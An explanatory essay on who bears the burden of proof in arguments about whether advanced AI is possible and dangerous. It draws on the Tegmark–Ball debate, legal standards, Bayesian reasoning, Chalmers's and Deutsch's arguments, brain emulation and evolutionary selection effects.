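# The burden of proof in arguments about whether advanced AI is possible and dangerous

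## What does it mean to bear the burden of proof?

The burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim, which fails without that support. People who disagree about whether advanced AI is possible or dangerous often disagree first about who has this burden. Advanced AI here means artificial systems that match or outdo people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a 2025 debate on his podcast, Liron Shapira asked two guests whether governments should ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses the whole human species) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, put the burden of proof on developers. He said a company with a very powerful system should have to convince independent experts that the system will not, for example, overthrow the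 US government. If the company can't, the regulator should tell it, "Come back when you can." Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the burden on the people who want the regulator. He said every top-down regulatory system carries "a high burden of proof", and he did not think anyone had shown that this one's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. He granted that he could not call the chance of catastrophe zero, because "I can't prove a negative."

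So each asked the other for proof. The Ethics Centre agrees with Tegmark. It argues that since there is no agreed scientific method for checking that AI systems do what people intend, those who raise concerns should not bear the burden of proof. Whether any of the three is right depends on what a burden of proof is for, and courts have the longest experience with using one.

### In court, where somebody assigns it

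A court has to reach a verdict even when the facts remain uncertain. According to the law-review article *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), legal burdens exist to compensate for that uncertainty. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) sets out how lawyers usually divide the burden. The burden of persuasion stays with one party for the whole trial, and that party loses if the jury is unconvinced. The burden of production is a duty to bring some evidence on a particular issue, and it can pass back and forth. There is also a tactical burden, which is the practical need for whichever side is currently losing to respond.

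The same work borrows an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. If M remains in doubt, M keeps the money, so A carries what Wigmore called the "risk of nonpersuasion". B can win without arguing, but staying silent is risky because B can't tell how weak an argument might be enough to persuade M. The Tegmark–Ball debate has the same structure, with a legislature in M's place. A legislature that remains in doubt passes nothing, so the person who wants a new law bears this risk, whether or not that is fair.

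The standard of proof is a separate matter from who bears the burden, and sets how much support they must provide. American civil courts mostly require a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), some civil cases require clear and convincing evidence, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Regulators also set standards. For example, Tegmark says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a nuclear power plant. Two people could agree that AI developers bear the burden and still disagree widely on policy if one would accept a plausible account and the other wants near certainty.

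A presumption is the position that holds by default until someone meets the burden of proof against it. Under the presumption of innocence, for example, a court treats the defendant as innocent without taking any view on whether he is, as Dare and Kingsbury (2008) point out in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*. In a New Zealand case they cite, police found cannabis in a man's pocket, but the judge dismissed the charge because the search had been unreasonable. A judge who cared only about the truth would have considered the cannabis as evidence, but courts care more about protecting rights and distribute burdens accordingly.

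### In open inquiry, where nobody does

Science and philosophy have no judge to assign the burden of proof, and Dare and Kingsbury think it generally shouldn't fall more heavily on one side. If the aim is to find out what is true, everyone who makes a claim should give reasons for it, and no view wins by default. They warn against uneven burdens with the example of stomach ulcers, which doctors in the early 1980s attributed to excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting a link to a bacterium in 1983 and ran a clear trial in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. On Dare and Kingsbury's reading, the profession had presumed the acid theory was true and demanded too much evidence for the bacterial one.

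They also point out that the old ulcer treatment was safe and worked well, while the antibiotics had real side effects. A doctor could reasonably have asked for extra evidence before changing the prescription, even if nobody had good grounds for favouring the acid theory. Evidence that is strong enough to justify believing a theory can still be too weak to justify acting on it.

Most theorists of argument think uneven burdens are far more common than Dare and Kingsbury allow. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* offers a way to reconcile the two views by separating the duty to have evidence from the duty to provide it. If you say that dinosaurs are extinct, normally nobody should ask you for evidence, but someone who denies it can expect to be asked at once. Both of you need grounds for what you believe, but only the other person needs to give them, because time is short and everyone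 already has the evidence for your side. When truth is the only aim, the duty to have evidence applies equally to both sides and never goes away. People can discharge or shift only the duty to provide it. So when someone in an AI debate says the burden has shifted, they can mean at most that it is the other side's turn to give evidence, not that their own view is true until somebody answers.

### Three rules for assigning the burden

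People who assign a burden of proof usually appeal to one of three rules, often without saying which. The asserter rule puts the burden on whoever makes the claim. The improbability rule puts it on whoever holds the less probable claim. The cost-of-error rule puts it on whoever wants others to rely on a claim that would do more damage if false. American evidence law mixes similar considerations. *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), from an evidence textbook, lists policy, possession of evidence and probabilities, in addition to a default under which plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims.

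In an example from Dare and Kingsbury, a handyman comes to clean the gutters of a two-storey house and finds his ladder too short. The owner offers his own and says it is safe. Under the asserter rule, the owner has the burden of proof because he made the claim. Dare and Kingsbury agree that the burden is his, but because of what happens if he is wrong. A hundred dirty gutters would be better than one fallen gutter-cleaner. The rules disagree if the owner says nothing, the handyman declares that the ladder will break, and nearly all ladders of that make are sound. The asserter and improbability rules then put the burden on the handyman, while the cost-of-error rule still puts it on the owner.

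The consequences of being wrong matter here only because one mistake is so much worse than the other. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* contrasts the ladder with a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road. Turning left by mistake would be as bad as turning right by mistake, so neither "it's to the left" nor "it's to the right" needs more support than the other.

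The rules also fail to settle who bears the burden of proof over AI. Suppose a critic says that a developer's next system could take control from people. Under the asserter rule, the critic must prove it. But a developer who replies that the system will stay under human control has also made an assertion. Most denials can be rewritten as assertions in this way, so the rule is a poor guide once both sides have spoken. The improbability rule needs an agreed probability, and there isn't one. In Shapira's debate, Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control, absent regulation, at over 90%. (The two events differ a little, but not by enough to explain the gap.) Each would use the rule to give the burden to the other. The cost-of-error rule seems to suit Tegmark best, because he fears extinction. But Ball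 fears a tyranny that he thinks licensing regimes make substantially more likely, and someone with that fear will want the regulators to prove their case first.

Who bears the burden of proof can also depend on who has access to the evidence. Tax authorities make taxpayers prove their income because taxpayers keep the records. Used-car buyers, by contrast, must look out for themselves even though the seller knows the car better, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet. Dare and Kingsbury accept both as exceptions to their view because they think each helps the truth come out. An AI company resembles both the taxpayer and the car seller because it knows its system best and has reasons to present it well.

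### Arguments from ignorance

People who misuse the burden of proof argue from ignorance, treating a lack of proof for a claim as proof of its opposite. Someone might argue that AI can take control from people because nobody has shown that it cannot, or that it cannot because nobody has shown that it can. The two arguments have the same form, and neither conclusion follows, even if one sounds more plausible than the other.

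The legal scholar Richard Gaskins complained that public debate increasingly relies on the argument "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* recounts his complaint and a reply from Allen, another legal scholar, who defended the practice in litigation. A court must decide under uncertainty, and rejecting a claim because it was not proved is fair when everyone knows the standard in advance. Both scholars can be right, because an acquittal settles what the state may do to the defendant without settling what he did.

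A lack of evidence counts against a claim when the evidence would probably have turned up if the claim were true. If a drug caused frequent heart attacks, a large trial would very likely show them, so a clean trial is good evidence that the drug is safe. If nobody has run a trial, the absence of reported heart attacks is almost no evidence of safety. Ball and Tegmark touched on this when Ball said he had not seen persuasive evidence for extinction, in particular for how it would mechanically come about. Tegmark answered that of course nobody has seen an extinction, or they would not be there talking. That is a good reply to a demand for past cases, but it doesn't address the missing mechanism. Researchers could describe a mechanism beforehand if there were one, so failing to find one after a serious search would be some evidence against the claim.

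### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes this exact. It needs two quantities. The prior probability is how likely a claim seems before counting the evidence under discussion. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds form the rule is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

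Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 50, multiplies the odds by 50. Someone who starts at 1% moves to odds of 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50 out of 149, or about 34%. Someone who starts at 10% moves from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 50 to 9, or about 85%.

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Odds after evidence with a ratio of 50 | Posterior probability |
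|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 50 to 9,999 | about 0.5% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 50 to 99 | about 34% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 50 to 9 | about 85% |

The three people in the table agree about how strong the evidence is, and none of them has made a mistake. But by the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not", the claim succeeds for the person who began at 10% and fails for the other two. Someone who began at 0.01%, Ball's figure, would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to reach even odds, which is why extraordinary claims are said to require extraordinary evidence. An apparent dispute over the burden of proof may therefore be a dispute over priors, in which case the two sides would do better to argue about the priors directly.

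Finding no evidence also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose testers search an AI system for a dangerous ability, using a method that never gives a false alarm and would find the ability nine times in ten if it were there. Finding nothing then has a ratio of 0.1, which lowers a probability of 50% to about 9%. If the method would find the ability only one time in ten, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability falls only to 47%, though the testers could report "We tested it and found nothing" in either case.

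### Which claim, and possible in what sense?

None of this helps until people say what they are trying to prove. Debates about AI run together at least five claims:

- Advanced AI is possible.
- Engineers can build it by methods they already know.
- It will come soon.
- It could acquire dangerous powers, meaning abilities and resources with which it could cause catastrophic harm or take control from people.
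- It would use them.

Evidence for one of these five claims may do little to support the next. Someone who thinks each claim is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all five are true at only about 33%. A sceptic also has to address more than one claim, because showing that the danger won't come soon doesn't rule it out later.

The disagreement between Ball and Tegmark shows why it is misleading to call one side believers and the other doubters. Ball expected that by roughly 2030 a system would have largely solved mathematics and be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, but he did not expect it to pose the risks that worry Tegmark. Tegmark said his concern was the same whether superintelligence arrived in three years or ten. They disagree mostly about the last two claims, and a proof that advanced AI is possible would not have resolved their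 disagreement.

The word "possible" also has several senses. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, which rules out a round square and very little else. It is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it. A signal faster than light is logically possible, but physics as we know it forbids one. Something is practically feasible if people could actually do it with the knowledge, money and time they have or can expect to get. A crewed voyage to another star is physically possible, but nobody can mount one. Ball granted physical possibility but disputed feasibility when he conceded that the laws of physics do not rule out AI that endangers people, then asked how close such systems are and how likely anyone is to build them.

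Who bears the burden of proof may depend on which sense of the term is meant. The philosopher Bill Lycan holds that anyone who calls something impossible, when it is not obviously so, must give an argument. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* finds this very controversial if it means that people may believe in the possibility with no evidence at all, and much more modest if it only settles who should speak next. Even on the stronger reading, Lycan's presumption supports only the claim that something is possible. Someone who says that engineers could build advanced AI within ten years, or that they could not, still needs evidence about machines, methods and money.

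## Does the human brain show that machine intelligence is possible?

Human brains are physical objects and they are intelligent, so a physical object can be intelligent. This is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to an existing instance. *Why no AGI?*, a 2015 post on the blog Conscious Entities, goes further, saying it seems natural that a machine must be able to do what the brain does. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a common name for human-level AI, the minimum that counts as advanced AI, and whether a system qualifies depends on what it does.

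The word "natural" hides an extra premise, and people who cite the brain often want conclusions that need several more.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the existence of brains |
|---|---|
| Intelligence can arise in matter | Brains produce intelligence by physical processes alone |
| An artefact could have it | People could arrange matter to do what brains do, without growing it the natural way |
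| A digital computer could have it | A program could reproduce the processes that matter, and reproducing them would be enough |
| It could exceed ours | Human brains are not the upper limit, and people could find a way past them |

The premises add up from row to row, except that a machine could exceed us without being a digital computer.

The human brain proves that matter can form an intelligent system, but not that people can build one. Similarly, a 500-year-old oak proves that matter can form such a tree, but nobody can make one in a workshop, or in less than 500 years. Brains come from growth in the womb and years of childhood, and their existence does not prove that there is another route or even, strictly, that a laboratory could grow one in a vat. The case for another route rests on experience with other organs. A dialysis machine, for example, does much of a kidney's filtering without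 resembling one. This is decent evidence that engineers can copy what an organ does without copying how it grew, although doctors understand kidneys far better than brains.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out premises that lead from the brain to AI, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. His argument runs roughly as follows:

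1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

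**The brain is a machine.** A machine here is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Chalmers says every organ of the body appears to fit this description, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. The premise doesn't require the brain to resemble a computer, so some well-known objections don't contradict it. Roger Penrose, for example, thinks brains rely on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build artificial systems that use the same processes.

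A strong dualist, who holds that some part of the mind is non-physical and changes what the brain does, can reject the premise. If nobody could emulate or artificially create that part, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this view, but he does not regard the matter as "entirely settled". He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. Someone who thinks that consciousness is non-physical but does not affect the neurons can accept his premise. The simple existence proof is open to the same objection, because it also assumes that the brain's physical processes alone produce human intelligence.

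**People will be able to emulate it.** One of the two reasons Chalmers gives for this is that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so they could emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. If that is true, emulation is physically possible, but it may not be feasible. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, so storing a single byte about each would take 10²⁶ bytes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which is around 40,000 times less. Nobody has collected those images.

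His other reason is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. This progress bears on feasibility, but only if a simulation can work at a level of detail much coarser than atoms, and nobody knows which level would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues note that, besides neurons and the synapses that connect them, an emulation might have to include things such as glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), hormones and the diffusion of signalling molecules.

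Researchers have made the most progress mapping the brains of small animals, and have complete wiring diagrams for a worm with 302 neurons and for the adult fruit fly. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, by Januszewski and Jain, presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Tom's Hardware, in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, reported that the map has over 166,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. By late 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

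A wiring diagram is also not a working brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring what a circuit does from its structure remains an unsolved problem, and that no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell precision. The start-up Eon Systems claims to have connected an emulation of a fly's whole brain to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video of the simulated fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. When The Decoder covered the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released the brain model, which came from a 2024 paper, but not the new part that drives the body, so outsiders could not yet check that part.

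The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the author recalls finding brain emulation absurd in 2023. That year, the Wellcome Trust estimated that the human checking for a mouse brain map would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole job would take up to 17 years. The author now sees a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million, and thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within a few decades.

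Chalmers allowed more time than that in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He guessed that people would simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He added a century for the remaining detail and another for the body and its surroundings, and admitted that these guesses were not science. The premise is plausible on that timescale, but it is still a forecast about technology, and the existence of brains does little to support it.

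Some commentators rejected both premises. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the commentaries, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is non-computational, and Francis Heylighen argued that it is inseparable from its environment. Chalmers answered that his argument never equates intelligence with information processing. If a body and a culture are essential, engineers can give the machine a robot body or simulate its surroundings too, at greater cost.

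**An emulation would be AI.** By definition, an emulation reproduces a brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so an emulation of a human brain counts as intelligent almost automatically. John Searle and others object that it might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a system that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. This version of the argument therefore leaves open whether the emulation would experience anything.

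Emulating a person requires more than copying their outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would reproduce the processes that store memories, so it would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

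### Why emulation stops at the human level

A perfect emulation of an average person would be about as intelligent as an average person. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a closer copy. Chalmers compares this with biological reproduction, which also creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it would not make our babies geniuses. People can get beyond the human level with an extendible method, which is one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Emulation alone doesn't look extendible, but machine learning does, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

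Running the copy faster doesn't make it more intelligent by Chalmers's definition, which separates speed from intelligence. The distinction may matter less in practice, because an emulation running at 100 times normal speed could do a century's thinking in a year, and its owner could run thousands of them. Chalmers expects emulations to speed up the search for something more intelligent, because fast copies could work on other methods and researchers could modify the copies or learn from them how thinking works. But each of these routes needs a further premise about what the research would find.

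Someone could also claim that humans are already as intelligent as any system can be, or that there is no easy path from human intelligence to anything greater. Chalmers sees little reason to believe either claim but does not rule them out. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit of intelligence were what a brain can achieve inside a skull on about 20 watts.

### Deutsch's argument from universality

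In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, to any level of detail, everything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. Brains are physical objects, so some program would do what a brain does. If this is right, we can know that a computer could be intelligent without waiting for neuroscience.

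The premise goes back to Deutsch's 1985 paper, *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proposed, in effect, that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can carry out every calculation that a person could do by following rules. Deutsch turned this into a claim about physics, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system people could build with finite resources. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the system, even statistically.

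A Turing machine fails this test in classical physics. A pendulum's angle can take any value in a continuous range, while the machine's possible inputs can be numbered one by one, so it can approximate the pendulum but never match it perfectly. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with a finite number of distinguishable states).

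A brain seems to be such a system. Deutsch cites a result from the physics of black holes, which limits the number of distinguishable states inside a surface of area A to

N = exp(Ac³ / 4ħG)

where c is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and G is the gravitational constant. For a surface that just encloses a human brain, the exponent is around 10⁶⁸. The number of states is therefore unimaginably large, but finite.

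All this depends on the physics being right. Deutsch wrote in 1985 that the question of whether nature obeys his principle "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He also saw nothing contradictory in a physical system that computes what no Turing machine can. By 2012 he sounded surer. In a passage from the full essay, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he wrote that universality was a guess until the 1980s, "when I proved it using the quantum theory of computation". His proof showed only that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. It is reasonable to believe that brains contain no physics beyond quantum theory, but the proof does not establish this.

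The authority of Church and Turing does not extend to the argument either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes some claims that now go by that name as very distantly related to the original.

The condition "enough time and memory" also leaves open whether AGI is feasible in practice, as Deutsch knew. He was certain that AGI was possible, but in the same essay he complained that AGI research had made no progress in six decades, and he was sure that nobody in 2012 knew how to program one.

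### The double pendulum

One objection to the existence proof is that the existence of one thing does not show that a fundamentally different thing can exist, and a program, unlike a brain, is not living tissue. People who make this objection also argue that computers cannot perfectly simulate even much simpler objects, so we should not assume that they can simulate a brain. The usual example is a double pendulum, a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end.

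Double pendulums are chaotic, which means that tiny differences in how they start grow very quickly. Suppose that the error in a simulation grows tenfold every two seconds:

error after t seconds = starting error × 10^(t/2)

A simulation that starts with an error of one part in a billion is therefore useless after about 18 seconds. Making the starting measurement ten times as accurate adds only two seconds. So the objection is right that no computer can track a real double pendulum indefinitely.

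But two real double pendulums, built as alike as possible and released from the same angle, will also soon move differently, and both are still double pendulums. A good simulation won't correctly predict where the lower arm will be after a minute, but it will predict how widely the arm tends to swing and how often it flips over.

Under Chalmers's definition, an emulation must reproduce the same patterns of behaviour but need not follow the same trajectory. If you had slept slightly worse last night, you would have had different thoughts today, but you would be about as intelligent. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to a book by Landgrebe and Smith, similarly argues that even if perfect models are unattainable, perfection may be unnecessary and even unhelpful.

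This reply deals with chaos, but it doesn't show that anyone can get the patterns right. A simulated pendulum swings realistically because physicists know the equations. If they left out gravity, the simulation would get the pendulum's general behaviour wrong, as well as its exact position after a minute. Nobody has equivalent equations for a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that current models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. The reply also offers little to someone who wants a copy of a particular person that will make the same choice as the original on a given day. Finally, it assumes that a computer can produce the patterns at all, and Deutsch needed his assumptions about physics to reach that conclusion.

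The rest of the objection also has some force. An emulation is like a brain in the respect that matters because it reproduces the brain's internal processes, which today's language models don't do. The brain proves that a physical system can do the tasks, but not that training on text will ever produce a machine that can do them all. People who fear AI because it would be unlike us have a similar problem, since the human brain is poor evidence for whatever would make AI different.

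### What birds showed about aircraft

Long before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, birds proved that something heavier than air could fly. They left nearly all other questions about flying machines unanswered, and people had watched them for thousands of years without learning when such a machine would arrive. Many inventors copied the flapping wings, but the Wrights succeeded with fixed wings, propellers and a petrol engine, and they could not have learned from birds whether an engine would be light enough.

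Birds were also a poor guide to what aircraft would become. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms and a fully loaded jumbo jet weighs about 400 tonnes, so anyone who took birds as the upper limit would have been wrong by a factor of 20,000. But birds didn't prove that jumbo jets were possible either. Predicting them required knowledge of lift, materials and engines. People also couldn't have learned from birds that aircraft would be used to bomb cities.

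The human brain refutes the claim that no physical system can be intelligent. We need other evidence to establish when machines could become intelligent, how to build them, how capable they could become and what dangers they might pose. The comparison with flight can also make us too confident, because we remember flight for having worked. The sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, yet after some seventy years of research nobody sells electricity from a fusion power station.

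The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* draws a lesson from flight that is less encouraging for machine intelligence. It argues that science offers no precedent for a computed model that is indistinguishable from the natural thing, since a flight simulator never leaves the ground. Calculation alone cannot move a body through the air, but it can add, so a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers. Intelligence is more like adding than flying if you judge it by outputs such as proofs, plans and instructions to a robot, but the comparison with flight is harder to dismiss if you think intelligence requires conscious experience.

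### Who owes what once someone has cited the brain

In *A Musing on the Difference Between Humans and Machines*, Data Skeptic puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that humans are more special than anything that could ever be engineered. This is fair because the claim is so sweeping. The brain is a working example of intelligence in matter, so a sceptic should name something that brains have, that intelligence needs and that no artefact could ever have. A non-physical mind, as strong dualists propose, would qualify if there were good evidence for it. Until a sceptic names such a thing and supports it, it is reasonable to believe that intelligent artefacts are possible, though Chalmers's caution about dualism still applies.

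A sceptic who doubts only that digital computers could be intelligent has a lighter burden of proof. This person can accept that some artefact could be intelligent and still ask why a program could be. The believer should argue for this first, because the brain is not obviously a digital computer. Deutsch's argument from universality and Chalmers's emulation argument are both good answers. In response, the sceptic has to say which process in the brain matters for intelligence and why a computer could not approximate it closely enough.

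The brain is much weaker evidence that engineers will build human-level AI soon, or that it will far exceed us. Brains would exist whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or in 2300, so their existence should barely change anyone's forecast of when it will arrive.

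## Does evolution show how hard intelligence is to build?

The existence of brains doesn't tell us how hard it is to make something intelligent, but the way brains came about might. Evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without planning anything. If a blind process could do that, engineers who can plan might do it much faster. Chalmers turns this thought into a second argument for AI, separate from his argument about emulating brains:

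1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Someone could object that evolution needed enormous luck, which engineers can't count on. Chalmers responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes it more plausible that people could do what evolution did, but anyone who thinks we owe our intelligence to extraordinary luck will deny that evolution produced it nonmiraculously. The new wording therefore clarifies the disagreement without resolving it. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, one that holds until somebody answers it.

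### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the evolutionary argument. Both assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce, meaning roughly that evolution would produce it on most planets with life, or at least would not need extraordinary luck to do so.

The argument from problem difficulty has the further premise that if intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build, whatever method they use. The argument from evolutionary algorithms concerns one method, in which a computer makes many variants of a program, keeps the ones that do best and varies those again. Its further premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past.

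The added premise about engineers is hard to support from evolution alone. Shulman argues in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that evolution gives an upper bound on how hard a problem is, and that foresight should make it easier. People have managed supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution. But living cells are a counterexample, because evolution produced them billions of years ago and nobody has yet built one from raw chemicals. Confidence that intelligence is more like flight than like a cell has to come from other evidence, such as the record of AI research. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

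The argument from evolutionary algorithms avoids this difficulty, since people can at least estimate computing power. But both versions fail if human intelligence was a fluke.

### The selection effect

Intelligence evolved on Earth, but it could still be very hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the easy case, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the hard case, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it.

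Whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely, all intelligent observers will find that it evolved on their own planet, just as every lottery winner has a winning ticket however bad the odds were. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. *Observer selection effects* lists coincidences in our past, including a moon that stabilises the Earth and a giant planet that deflects comets, and points out that every intelligent species would have such coincidences in its past.

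On this reasoning, observers are certain to find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it evolves easily or not, so this observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Someone who began at 50% that intelligence is easy to evolve should stay at 50%. Finding bats, however, does tell us something about how common echolocation is, because our existence doesn't depend on them. Suppose that echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours that have observers. Finding bats is then 100 times more probable if echolocation is common, so even odds become 100 to 1 in favor of its being common.

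The ratio is 1 only if observers would exist whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. If it is hard, a universe with a few billion planets would almost certainly contain no observers, so the existence of any would favour the easy case. But the universe may be infinite, or large enough that even extremely unlikely events happen somewhere.

The selection effect doesn't show that intelligence was a fluke, either. Sceptics who say it was and believers who say it wasn't have the same burden of proof, and neither group can meet it by pointing out that we exist.

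### Does existing count as evidence?

The reasoning so far relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so you learn nothing from finding that you do too.

Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which is that because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your room number.

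| | Before you see your room number | After you see that it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| With self-indication added | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

A low number is certain after heads but has a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so seeing one raises the odds of heads by a factor of 100 in both rows. The rows differ because self-indication has already raised the odds of tails by the same factor, as tails creates 100 times as many people.

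Shulman gives a more everyday example that makes self-indication look sensible. A radio host flips a coin, then calls one number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should strongly suspect tails. People who accept self-indication think existing is like getting the call. The obvious objection is that someone who isn't called can notice that the phone didn't ring, whereas someone who never exists can't notice anything.

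A lot depends on who is right. Suppose intelligence evolves on either one in ten planets with life or one in a million. The easy case then produces 100,000 times as many civilisations, so under self-indication the likelihood ratio is 100,000 instead of 1. Someone who began with a 1% credence that intelligence is easy to evolve would then put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour. If the hard case is instead Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, hardly any evidence could outweigh the ratio. Even if everything else we knew made the hard case a trillion trillion times more probable than the easy one, a believer in self-indication should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case is false.

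Self-indication favours a middle case, in which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years, over one in which it evolves as quickly as possible. If intelligence appeared early and everywhere, few civilisations would be in our position, living on an old planet and seeing no aliens.

Many people find it suspicious that such a strong conclusion about biology needs so little biology. Shulman and Bostrom mention another awkward result, which is that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. In the LessWrong discussion of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a commenter blamed this on careless use of infinity, not on the assumption. That may be right, but the ten-billion-dollar bet is also hard to accept, and it involves no infinities. Philosophers have not settled the matter, so anyone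 who bases the evolutionary argument on self-indication has to defend that assumption. The alternative is to look for evidence that is unaffected by the selection effect.

### Octopuses and crows

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, provides some evidence about how hard intelligence is to build. We could only ask this question if intelligence had evolved among our own ancestors, but that selection effect doesn't guarantee clever animals in other lineages.

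The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Our line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are also very intelligent. Since intelligence like this evolved several times on one planet, evolution probably didn't need astronomical luck to get from a worm to animals like these.

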